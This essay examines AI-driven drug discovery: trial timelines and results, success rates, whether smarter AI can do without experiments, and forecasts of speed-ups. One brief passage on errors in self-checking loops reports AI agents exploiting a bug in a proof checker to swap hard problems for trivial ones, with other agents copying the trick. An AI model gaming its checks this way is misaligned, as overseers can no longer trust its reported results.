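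Rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis, and the approved drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it. The table's dates up to Phase 2 come from Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) and *First Generative AI Drug Begins Phase II Trials with Patients* (2023). The planned dates come from a company briefing that Proffitt (2026) reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

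| Step | Date | Time since the project began |
|---|---|---|
| Project begins | About August 2019 | – |
| Insilico announces its chosen molecule | February 2021 | 1.5 years |
| First people take a very small dose | November 2021 | 2.3 years |
| Phase 1 begins | February 2022 | 2.5 years |
| First Phase 2a patients | June 2023 | 3.8 years |
| First Phase 3 patient | September 2026 | 7.1 years |
| Phase 3 results (planned) | December 2029 | 10.3 years |
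| Approval (planned) | September 2030 | 11.1 years |

Insilico took a little over two years to get from the start of the project to the first human dose. The rough norm is four to seven, so it saved perhaps two to five years. If its plan holds, the drug will then take 8.8 years to get from the first human dose to approval, slightly longer than the American median of 8.3. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the work before trials, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". The whole path would be about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as if the work before trials had taken the usual time.

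The trials are slow even though Insilico skipped one. The company went straight from Phase 2a to Phase 3 in China, without the larger Phase 2b trial that often comes between them, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Skipping Phase 2b saves time but adds risk, and any company could do it without AI.

Insilico also reported spending about $2.6 million to find the target and the molecule, and compared this with a typical $430 million for preclinical work. The comparison overstates the savings, because the $430 million is an average per approved drug that includes the cost of failed projects.

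#### The Phase 2a result

The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 hospitals in China. For 12 weeks, four groups took a placebo, 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Patients could continue their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres.

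Each group had only about 18 patients, so the result is very uncertain. The trial's paper in *Nature Medicine* gives a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 186 millilitres for the 60 mg group and −116 to 76 for the placebo group. Given those intervals, the difference between the groups could plausibly be between slightly below zero and about 240 millilitres. The 98.4 figure is also the best of three doses, which makes it more likely that chance raised it. The most notable side effects were liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium, all rare according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

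The result justified a larger trial but was weak evidence that the drug works. Another drug for the same disease, pamrevlumab, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 48-week Phase 2 trial of 103 patients and then failed in Phase 3 in 2023.

#### Four years for a one-year treatment

Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial starts if all goes well. Insilico is planning for about four years, with 26 months to recruit the patients, a year to treat the last of them, about four months to report the results and apply for approval, and six months for the regulator's review.

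Recruitment is therefore the longest step. With about 50 hospitals taking part, each needs to find only one patient every four months. If recruitment took half as long, approval would come about a year sooner, which would fit the three-year estimate, but treatment would still take a year.

### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays inflammatory signals. Researchers knew TYK2 was a promising target for psoriasis, partly because people born with a less active form of the enzyme are less likely to have the disease. The first TYK2 blocker, deucravacitinib (sold as Sotyktu), won approval in 2022, according to BioPharma Dive.

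The biotechnology company Nimbus Therapeutics combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds in search of a more selective molecule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a report in the trade publication PharmaVoice. Such simulations calculate the forces between atoms to estimate how tightly a molecule will bind to its target. They are accurate but slow, so chemists often use machine learning to choose which compounds to simulate.

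BioSpace describes zasocitinib as "designed with AI", but Peter Tummino, president of research and development at Nimbus, told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. Simulation of this kind was an established tool of drug chemistry long before today's AI models.

Whether or not zasocitinib counts as AI-designed, its trial results are strong. Two Phase 3 trials compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, versus 11% to 13% on the placebo. Between a quarter and a third of the zasocitinib patients had completely clear skin, and more than 90% of those who responded kept the benefit to week 60, according to AJMC (2026).

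A third trial compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Campbell 2026, *EADV 2026*). Both drugs block the same enzyme, so the difference must come from the molecule and its dose. This is the best evidence so far that computational design can produce a better medicine, not just a faster one to develop. The trial can't show how much machine learning contributed, or whether chemists would have found an equally good molecule without it.

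Medical problems, whether or not treatment caused them, were also more common on zasocitinib during the first 16 weeks. Takeda, which bought the drug from Nimbus, reports them in 62.1% of patients on zasocitinib, 50.5% on apremilast and 46.9% on the placebo. Serious problems affected 3.0%, 1.5% and less than 1%, respectively. Takeda found no new safety concerns, and the most common problems were colds, other infections of the nose and throat, and acne.

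Zasocitinib is much less useful as evidence that AI saves time. Nimbus was already working on TYK2 in 2017, when it formed a partnership with the drug company Celgene, so it took about three years or more to find the compound, which is not unusually fast. Nimbus had Phase 2b results by late 2022, shortly before Fierce Biotech's *Takeda bets $4B upfront on Nimbus' phase 3-ready prospect* reported the sale to Takeda. The FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). That is more than four years after the Phase 2b results, even though the drug's effect is large and visible on the skin within 16 weeks. Most of the remaining time went on setting up and filling large trials, following patients for longer, and preparing and reviewing the application.

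### Candidates that companies dropped

MedCity News (2023) lists disappointing trials of AI-discovered drugs that year in eczema, schizophrenia and cancer. The table covers these areas and includes some other prominent failures.

| Drug | Disease | What AI did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Helped design the molecule | Sumitomo dropped it because the Phase 1 results did not meet its criteria |
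| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Helped choose the target | In 2023 it proved safe in Phase 2a but relieved itching and inflammation no better than a placebo |
| Ulotaront (Sumitomo and PsychoGenics) | Schizophrenia | Picked out the compound from its effects on the behaviour of mice | In 2023 it did no better than a placebo in two Phase 3 trials |
| EXS-21546 (Exscientia) | Cancer | Helped design the molecule | In 2023 Exscientia stopped because it doubted that any dose would be both effective and safe enough |
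| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Helped choose the target | In 2024 Verge stopped after an early trial showed no sign of benefit |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Found a new use for an existing compound | In 2025 Recursion stopped because longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit |

Like many conventional drugs, four of the six (BEN-2293, ulotaront, VRG50635 and REC-994) were safe enough to keep testing but didn't help patients enough. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) counts Verge's VRG50635 among the field's high-profile setbacks. Verge had used AI on data from human tissue, which should be a better guide to human disease than mice, but still didn't find a target that helped patients.

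REC-994 shows that early results like rentosertib's may not last. Brain scans after a year of treatment suggested that the highest dose might be shrinking the malformations, but the apparent benefit later disappeared.

Sumitomo saw a clear benefit from ulotaront in an early trial, but the drug failed in two larger ones. It may have been less effective than it first appeared, or the later trials may have been worse at detecting its effect. Patients on the placebo improved unusually much in both later trials, which can hide a real effect.

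### Isomorphic Labs has yet to report a trial

Isomorphic Labs has no trial results yet, though many people expect it to be the best test of modern AI in drug design. The company is a sister of Google DeepMind and uses successors of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, expected its first drugs to enter trials by the end of 2025. In July 2025 the company's president told Fortune (2025) that it had not yet begun testing in people, and the company later moved the date to the end of 2026, according to AgentScout (2026). In April 2026 it was still "gearing up to go into the clinic".

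In May, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $2.1 billion, partly to advance its drug candidates, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle. A delay of a year is common in drug development and is not evidence that the drugs are poor. But the company began in 2021, so even if it meets the new date, its first trial will have taken five years to reach, twice as long as Insilico took with rentosertib. Isomorphic spent some of that time building AI models that later projects can reuse.

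### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) gives the most widely cited count. It found that drugs from companies founded around AI had a Phase 1 success rate of 80% to 90%, far above the usual range of 40% to 65% given by Dubach. Their Phase 2 success rate was about 40%, close to the historical average.

These rates come from a small number of drugs. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of 68% to 97%. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of 12% to 74%. The Phase 1 advantage is therefore probably more than luck, but the Phase 2 sample is too small to tell whether AI makes drugs much better, much worse or no different.

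Jayatunga and colleagues think the Phase 1 result shows that AI is good at designing molecules with the properties a drug needs, such as being safe and staying in the body long enough. That is plausible, because chemists have a lot of data on these properties and can test them quickly. But the drugs were not a random sample, since some acted on targets that earlier drugs had shown to be fairly safe. Passing Phase 1 also depends partly on a company's decision to continue. A large company may drop a safe drug because the market looks too small, while a young company with only one or two drugs has a strong reason to keep going. And because the label is so loose, the result depends on which drugs researchers count.

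If the Phase 1 advantage is real and AI makes no difference afterwards, about 12% of drugs would reach approval instead of 6.7%, assuming an 85% pass rate in Phase 1 and Norstella's rates for the later stages. That would yield nearly twice as many medicines from the same number of candidates. But if young companies are simply sending weaker drugs on to Phase 2, more of them will fail there and much of the gain will disappear.

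More recent assessments are no more encouraging. A 2026 perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, led by Andreas Bender, called the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, yet very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase 2.

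David Shaywitz, who co-wrote the perspective, explains part of the problem in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). When he and his colleagues modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at different stages, better success in trials, especially around Phase 2, mattered most. But most AI work has gone into finding molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of labelled data for that task.

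### What can today's drugs tell us about more capable AI?

Trial results lag several years behind the AI that produced the drugs. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Insilico had chosen the molecule that became rentosertib by early 2021, before general-purpose language models could do useful research. A weak record for drugs from that period is therefore little evidence against the AI systems of 2026, and even less against much better ones.

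The same delay will make it hard to recognise an improvement. Rentosertib's first Phase 2a results arrived in November 2024, just over five years after the project began. At that pace, a drug project started now with the best available AI would produce its first evidence of benefit in early 2032.

One success won't settle the matter either. If better AI raised the Phase 2 success rate from Norstella's 28% to 50%, about 35 drugs would have to complete Phase 2 to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standards. If the rate rose only to 40%, they would need about 115. Insilico, one of the most productive companies in the field, has 8 drugs in Phase 1. Researchers will therefore have to combine results from many companies, which makes an agreed definition of "AI-designed" important.

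Some of this evidence will also apply to drugs designed by better AI. Patients will take rentosertib for 52 weeks because their disease develops slowly, regardless of how the drug was designed. Zasocitinib needed more than four years after Phase 2b despite its large effect.

The failures are harder to interpret. The AI of the time may have made poor use of the available data, in which case better AI should help, or the data may not have contained the answer. Shaywitz leans towards the second explanation for much of biology. He argues that AI does best when it has enough relevant observations, a clear goal, and fast, reliable feedback. AlphaFold had all of these, because biologists had spent decades determining protein structures by experiment. AI has much less data for predicting whether blocking a new target will help a patient, and results from one laboratory or cell type may not hold in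 another.

Trials of today's drugs could supply some of the missing data. Insilico plans to measure proteins in samples from its Phase 3 patients to learn how rentosertib acts in the body and which other diseases it might treat. Even if the drug fails, those measurements could help AI choose better targets, though the main results won't be available until late 2029.

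## Could a far more capable AI manage with far fewer experiments?

An AI that reasoned much better might need less data than Insilico plans to collect from its Phase 3 patients, because it could learn more from each measurement or choose better measurements. This is a strong reason to expect fewer experiments, but a weaker reason to expect shorter ones. Some medical questions also can't be answered with any data that exist today.

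### Learning more from the same data

*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the boldest case that a far more capable AI could manage with far fewer experiments. The people in the story stand for an AI that thinks much faster than humans, and the slow-witted aliens who send them a message stand for humans. In a world where one person in a thousand could be an Einstein, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second. Over a month and a half, people record about four million of these signals. They work out that the signals form a grid, and many come to think it shows objects in five-dimensional space. More grids arrive ten years apart, and by the fifth grid, people can predict the next one almost exactly.

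Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence far less efficiently than is possible. He claims that an ideal reasoner, watching a falling apple through a webcam, would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that there is a limit, because the answer to one yes-or-no question can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Even at that rate, 27 answers are enough in principle to pick one hypothesis out of 100 million.

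According to Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed*, also from 2008, Einstein found his theory of gravity by noticing features that the known laws of physics shared and looking for the simplest law of gravity that had them too. One such feature is that nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving. Einstein didn't work backwards from astronomical measurements. In Yudkowsky's view, he "used the data he already had, more effectively".

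Yudkowsky writes that Einstein made no mistake that needed further evidence to correct, but in 1913 Einstein published a version of the theory with the wrong equations. Astronomers had measured an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of about 45 arcseconds a century, and this version accounted for only 18. In a letter of November 1915 to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld, Einstein gave this failure as one of his reasons for dropping it. Reasoning had taken him close to the answer, and a measurement helped him see that his equations were wrong. But that measurement was decades old, so the episode shows how much a good reasoner can do without new experiments.

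Physics may also be an unusually favourable case. Its basic laws are few and simple, so a preference for simple theories helps a lot in finding them. The human body, by contrast, is the result of billions of years of evolutionary accidents. The laws of physics allow countless different enzymes, so we can only find out which ones a human liver contains by observation.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) offer a thought experiment that points the other way from Yudkowsky's. They imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. Yudkowsky was writing about an ideal reasoner, while they were writing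 about models like today's, so both could be right.

### Findings that nobody has connected

In medicine, much evidence goes unused because no one can read it all. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed two sets of papers that rarely cited each other. One reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold, tend to have unusually thick blood. The other reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients.

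An AI that has read every paper could look for millions of such links. It could also search the many genetic findings that drug companies have barely used. But Swanson's idea still needed a trial, and some equally plausible links will turn out to be false.

### Choosing better experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), an essay on superintelligent AI, suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. A simple case gives almost exactly this ratio.

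Suppose one of 1,024 genes makes a cancer cell resistant to a drug, and every gene is equally likely to be responsible. Switching off one gene at a time takes about 500 tests on average to find it, and about a thousand in the worst case. Switching off half of the genes at once shows which half contains the resistance gene. Ten such tests are enough, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. The ten tests can also run at the same time. The researcher gives each gene a different ten-digit binary number and, in each test, switches off all the genes that have a 1 in a particular position, using a different position for each test. Each result then gives one digit of the resistance gene's number.

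Nobody, however clever, could manage with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests here. But knowledge from earlier research can lower the number. Someone with good reason to suspect only eight of the genes would need three. A measurement with more than two possible results would also reduce the number of tests.

The ideal design may not work in biology, because a cell with 512 genes switched off would probably die whatever the drug did. The design would also save mostly money rather than time. If each test takes three weeks, a laboratory with enough equipment to test all 1,024 genes at once would get its answer in three weeks, the same as with the ideal design. Needing fewer experiments shortens a project mainly when they have to be done one after another, as with the rounds of small trials that produced CAR-T therapy.

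### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, gave the classic reply to such hopes in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. Thinkism is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagined an AI smarter than any human appearing one day in 2045, and said that "not much" would happen the next day. He argued that no one could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Getting those data takes experiments on living things, which last for days, months or years.

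Kelly anticipated the reply that an AI could simulate a cell instead. The simulation might run very fast, but scientists would still have to check it against real cells, and those tests would run only as fast as the cells do. He agreed that AI would speed up science and raise questions no human would think of, but he rejected the idea of instant discoveries.

*Think Twice*, a response to Kelly, points to the Second World War, when money, people and urgency produced radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons in about six years. It adds that an AI might not need to understand everything about a cell. To prevent ageing, for example, it might be enough to repair damage faster than it builds up, without knowing how to keep every cell young. This is a good point, because people often overestimate how much they need to know before they can act. The essay is less convincing when it suggests building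 chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed, because someone would have to show that the imitation behaves like the cell.

Kelly made fun of a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours. AlphaFold can now predict many proteins' shapes in minutes, but it learned from a database of measured structures that took five decades to build, at an estimated cost of up to $50 billion. That database covers fewer of the possibilities for proteins bound to one another or to drug-like molecules. In those cases, the accuracy of such models depends heavily on how closely a new case resembles the training examples.

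Genewein and colleagues expect far more from AI than Kelly did, but they agree with him that it would still need experiments. They write that even digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to wait for the outcomes, because the physical world runs in real time. Only a sufficiently precise simulation could avoid the wait, and they doubt one is possible for systems such as living organisms or the weather.

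Their theoretical argument is more general. They describe AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. It considers every world a computer could simulate and updates its beliefs perfectly as evidence arrives. No other learner makes fewer wrong predictions on average across those worlds, with simpler ones counting for more. But AIXI still explores, because finding out how its world works leads to better results later. Yudkowsky measured humans against the same theory of ideal prediction. The theory supports his claim that people waste most of their evidence, but it gives no reason to think that a perfect reasoner could do without new evidence.

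### When two explanations fit all the data

Suppose doctors examine 1,000 people and find that those with a high level of a certain blood protein are much more likely to have a disease.

| | Have the disease | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| High protein | 100 | 100 |
| Normal protein | 40 | 760 |

The protein may cause the disease. In that case, 20% of people have a high level for some unrelated reason, and the high level raises their risk of the disease from 5% to 50%. Or the disease may raise the level of the protein. In that case, 14% of people get the disease for other reasons, and 71% of them then develop a high level, compared with 12% of healthy people. Both explanations predict exactly the numbers in the table.

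The rule for updating beliefs is:

*odds after the data = odds before × (chance of the data if the protein is the cause ÷ chance of the data if the disease is the cause)*

The two chances are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought the protein was 70% likely to be the cause before the survey should still think so after it. Giving the same survey to a million people wouldn't change that, and neither would having a better reasoner interpret the results.

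A trial of a drug that keeps the protein at a normal level would show whether the protein causes the disease. If it does, the drug will reduce the share of people who develop the disease from 14% to 5%; otherwise the share will stay at 14%. By the usual statistical standards, about 220 people in each group would be enough to tell the difference, but the trial would have to last as long as the disease takes to develop.

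Doctors once faced a similar puzzle with C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation that is often high in people who later have heart attacks. They solved it with genetic evidence instead of a drug. In 2011 an international collaboration combined 47 studies of nearly 200,000 people and found that gene variants that raise levels of the protein for life didn't increase heart disease, so the protein is probably not a cause. A very capable AI could find many more datasets that separate rival explanations. It would be stuck only where the explanations fit everything anyone has measured equally well, which is most likely for a new drug that works in a way no natural gene variant imitates.

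In Yudkowsky's own story, for example, two theories of the first grid remain after years of study. According to one, the grid shows objects in five dimensions. According to the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that develops step by step according to fixed rules. A civilisation full of Einsteins can't decide between them until the first 128 signals of the second grid arrive ten years later.

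### What a virtual cell predicts

If simulations were accurate enough, they could provide some of the missing observations. The most ambitious attempt in biology is the "virtual cell", an AI model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change such as a drug or the loss of a gene. Greka, in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, calls this task the "cell perturbation prediction problem" and sees it as the key to finding good drug targets. A successful model might predict, for example, that the cancer drug vorinostat makes certain tumour-suppressing genes more active, and trace this effect to the enzymes the drug blocks.

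Most current models predict gene activity. To get training data, researchers change a single gene in each of many thousands of cells, then break the cells open and count the RNA copies that each of about 20,000 genes has produced. The model is given the typical state of unchanged cells and the name of the changed gene, and predicts the new activity of every other gene. Researchers train the model to reduce its errors, then test it on changes they kept out of the training data.

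A test like this needs a simple method for comparison, and Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders supplied several in *Nature Methods* in 2025. In one experiment, scientists had made 100 genes more active, one at a time, and had done the same with 124 pairs of genes. The team trained seven deep-learning models on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other pairs. The simple method added the two single effects together. If one gene raised a third gene's activity by two units and the other lowered it by one, the method predicted a rise of one for the pair. None of the seven models did better than this method, even though it can't represent interactions between genes, which a virtual cell should be good at.

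Other results from 2025 are more favourable. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained a model called State on more than 100 million cells that researchers had deliberately changed, and reported that it beat simple methods. However, State's main task was a different one, which was to predict the effect of a known change in a new type of cell. Another team argued that some common scoring methods hide real differences between models, and that deep learning beats simple methods when the scoring is better. This disagreement shows how hard it is to tell when a virtual cell is good enough to replace an experiment. These models will improve, but even a perfect virtual cell would not predict what happens to the patient.

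### A simulator that replaced animal tests

Simulation has already replaced animal experiments in testing the software of the artificial pancreas, a device for people with type 1 diabetes. People with this disease make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and have to supply it themselves. The device does this automatically, using a sensor under the skin to measure sugar, software to calculate a dose, and a pump to deliver it. A mistake in the software could kill the user, so developers used to test it in animals first.

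In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for those animal tests. It contains 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. About a dozen equations describe how sugar and insulin move through each patient's body, and a few dozen numbers vary from patient to patient. The simulator also imitates the errors of real sensors and the way real pumps release insulin. Developers can try a new program on all 300 patients in an afternoon, including with meals and doses that would be dangerous to test on people.

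The simulator worked for three main reasons. The problem has few variables, and the most important is a single number, the blood sugar level. Measurements are plentiful, since a sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, and the Padua team had also tracked labelled sugar through the bodies of about 200 volunteers after a meal. And physiologists had studied insulin since the 1920s, so they knew which equations to write. It also helped that the simulator only had to test software for dosing a familiar drug, not predict the effects of a new molecule.

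Trials in people still followed, and they mattered. The first version represented dangerously low blood sugar poorly and covered single meals but not how a patient's response to insulin changes over the day. The developers corrected these faults in later versions using new data from patients.

### How much data is missing?

A virtual cell can't be checked against before-and-after measurements of any one cell. *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) points out that the best method for studying a white blood cell is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables once. An artificial pancreas simulator's predictions, by contrast, can be checked against one patient's readings for weeks.

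The largest collections now cover hundreds of millions of cells, but most of these data only record what cells are like. Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded the drug company insitro, wants data on what happens when researchers deliberately change something. In her August 2026 essay *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*, she estimates that a causal map of human biology would take about 1,000 times as much of this data as exists now, according to the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech (2026). She doubts that AI could fill the gap by reading, because papers can only describe experiments that somebody has done. The essay's companion, Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, describes some of the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the 1,000-fold figure is best read as one of them.

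Koller also has a commercial interest in the answer. DeepTech reports that insitro has raised about $800 million and collected more than 20 petabytes of data from automated cell experiments. That data would be worth more if it were what drug research mainly lacked. None of insitro's own drugs had reached human trials by August. Her general point doesn't depend on the exact figure, though. The protein table above shows why observational data can leave a cause uncertain no matter how much of it there is.

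A thousandfold gap may not last very long. Markov Bio reported in a 2022 essay that the number of cells in each study added to the Human Cell Atlas, an international project to map the body's cells, had been growing tenfold in a little under three years. If data on deliberate changes grew at the same pace, they would increase a thousandfold in about nine years. Cost would be a problem, though. Markov Bio found that the price of DNA sequencing, which most of these methods rely on, had been halving about every two years. At that rate it would fall about 23-fold in nine years, so a thousand times as much sequencing would still cost more than 40 times as much as today's.

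Markov Bio also makes the opposing case. It argues that biologists limit themselves by looking for mechanisms people can understand. It says they should instead train large models to predict and control living systems directly, and expect the results to improve steadily with scale, as language models have. On this view, nobody needs to draw Koller's causal map, because a large enough model could learn which treatment works without anyone knowing why.

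That could well happen for questions where data are easy to get. But Markov Bio itself says the main bottleneck of the next few decades will be "biocompute", roughly the capacity to run experiments in living stand-ins for the body. So the two sides disagree more about what to do with experimental data than about whether to collect them. Also, a model that steadily improves at predicting how cultured cells behave won't necessarily improve as much at predicting how patients respond.

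Plesa's objection applies to both. If every measurement is a single snapshot, even a thousand times as many may not show the order of events inside a cell. Plesa wants instruments that can follow many variables in a living cell as it reacts, and says that current tools can't be fast, broad and harmless to the cell at once. AI might help invent such instruments. Aviv Regev, Genentech's head of research, said in an interview with Nuwer (2026) that AI can also fill some gaps in the data and guide researchers to the measurements that would improve the model most.

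### Errors in a loop with no outside check

An AI with a good enough simulator might skip the measurements, test its ideas in the simulator and build on the results. Small errors would then accumulate. The table shows the chance that a whole chain of reasoning is right if each step depends on the one before, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them.

| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
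|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Errors do less damage in real research, because some don't matter and others lead to results so odd that someone notices. But the danger already exists in practice. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that made a small error while investigating a molecule's possible side effects on the liver and bile ducts, and carried on.

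Checking the work with experiments can make a long chain of reasoning much more reliable. Suppose that each step is 95% reliable and that an experiment after every ten steps always reveals whether something has gone wrong. If it has, the AI repeats those ten steps. Completing a 20-step chain then takes about 33 steps on average, including repeats, and the final answer is right. Without the experiments, it would be right only 36% of the time.

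Searching for the best idea makes matters worse, because it tends to select ideas that the model overrates. Suppose an AI uses a model with a typical error of 10 percentage points to score 1,000 drugs, none of which works. By chance alone, the top-scoring drug will appear to help about 32% of patients. With a million useless drugs, that figure rises to about 49%. If the AI then adds these scores to its training data as though they were measurements, the next version of the model will learn to reproduce the errors. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that naively training a model on its own output repeatedly can make its performance level off or even decline.

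Self-generated data can be extremely useful when there is an exact way to check it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, became better than any human at chess by playing against itself, because the rules of chess determine exactly who has won. But even a check that seems exact can have a flaw. Genewein and colleagues describe a group of AI agents that had to prove difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some reported it.

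A drug ultimately has to be tested in patients, and a faster AI will take more steps while it waits for each trial's result. An AI that takes 100 steps during a trial, with a 99% chance of getting each one right, has a 37% chance of making no mistake before the result arrives. If a later version takes 1,000 steps in the same time, it needs a 99.9% chance of getting each one right to do as well.

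## How large a speed-up do the main forecasts expect?

Published forecasts range from a one-third cut in the time needed to develop a drug to a cure for nearly all disease within a decade. They differ partly because some forecasters predict how fast researchers will make discoveries, while others predict how many drugs will reach the market, how long each will take to develop, or how many people will still be ill.

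### Amodei's century in a decade

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, October 2024) is the best-known high forecast. Amodei assumes that "powerful AI" already exists, by which he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that such AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual rate.

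The tenfold figure comes from an argument about a small number of discoveries. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major enabling discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or changing living things, and that these drive more than half of all progress in the field. His examples include cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He thinks more intelligence could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, for four reasons:

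- The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general.
- Successful projects often had little money or began as afterthoughts.
- Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them at the same time.

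The delay with CRISPR is the best of these reasons, because it suggests that scientists had missed an opportunity in existing knowledge. But such opportunities are easy to see in hindsight, and biologists know of many other oddities in bacteria that have led to nothing useful. Repeated success is weaker evidence, since a scientist who makes one great discovery also attracts money, equipment and good students.

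Amodei then argues that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the enabling discoveries. If exactly half of progress came from those discoveries and only that half became ten times as fast, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast if the two halves simply add together, or 1.8 times as fast under the strong bottlenecks in Benjamin Jones's model. For overall progress to become nearly ten times as fast, the later work has to speed up too.

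Turning a discovery into a treatment has been slow in the past. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in 2023. With a delay like that, even discoveries that powerful AI made in its first year would reach patients after Amodei's ten years were over. He therefore assumes a much shorter delay, about one year "end-to-end for a drug". Teslo was right to attribute this figure to him. Amodei bases it on the COVID-19 vaccines and on the expectation that AI will find treatments with large, obvious benefits. He also assumes that developers can test many drugs at once and that each advance needs only "a few tries".

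Three one-year attempts fit easily into five years, but if each attempt takes eight years, only one fits into a decade. So far, large benefits haven't been enough to shorten the process that much, as zasocitinib's slow path after Phase 2 shows.

Amodei thinks some delays are unavoidable. He is open to the idea that AI could achieve 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one. Achieving 1,000 years of progress in 10 years would require the same rate as 100 in one, 100 times today's. He treats the two cases differently because experiments take a certain amount of time and researchers have to repeat some of them in sequence, but they can run any number of unrelated projects at the same time.

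### Why Amodei expects the limits to loosen

Amodei names five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- missing data
- systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict
- human constraints, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

He expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, he argues, AI will find ways around most of them, and only the laws of physics will stay fixed. For example, AI might develop a laboratory test that replaces an animal study, design an instrument to collect missing data, or help create places where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy.

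This is plausible in the long run, but his forecast covers only 5 to 10 years, and getting around a limit also takes time. The SABRE project, for example, took 12 years to win the FDA's acceptance of bone density as a substitute for fractures. If AI did the same work in three years, that would still use up a large part of the period. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar objection in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). He agreed with much of Amodei's essay but expected slower progress, because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws are harder to get around than Amodei does.

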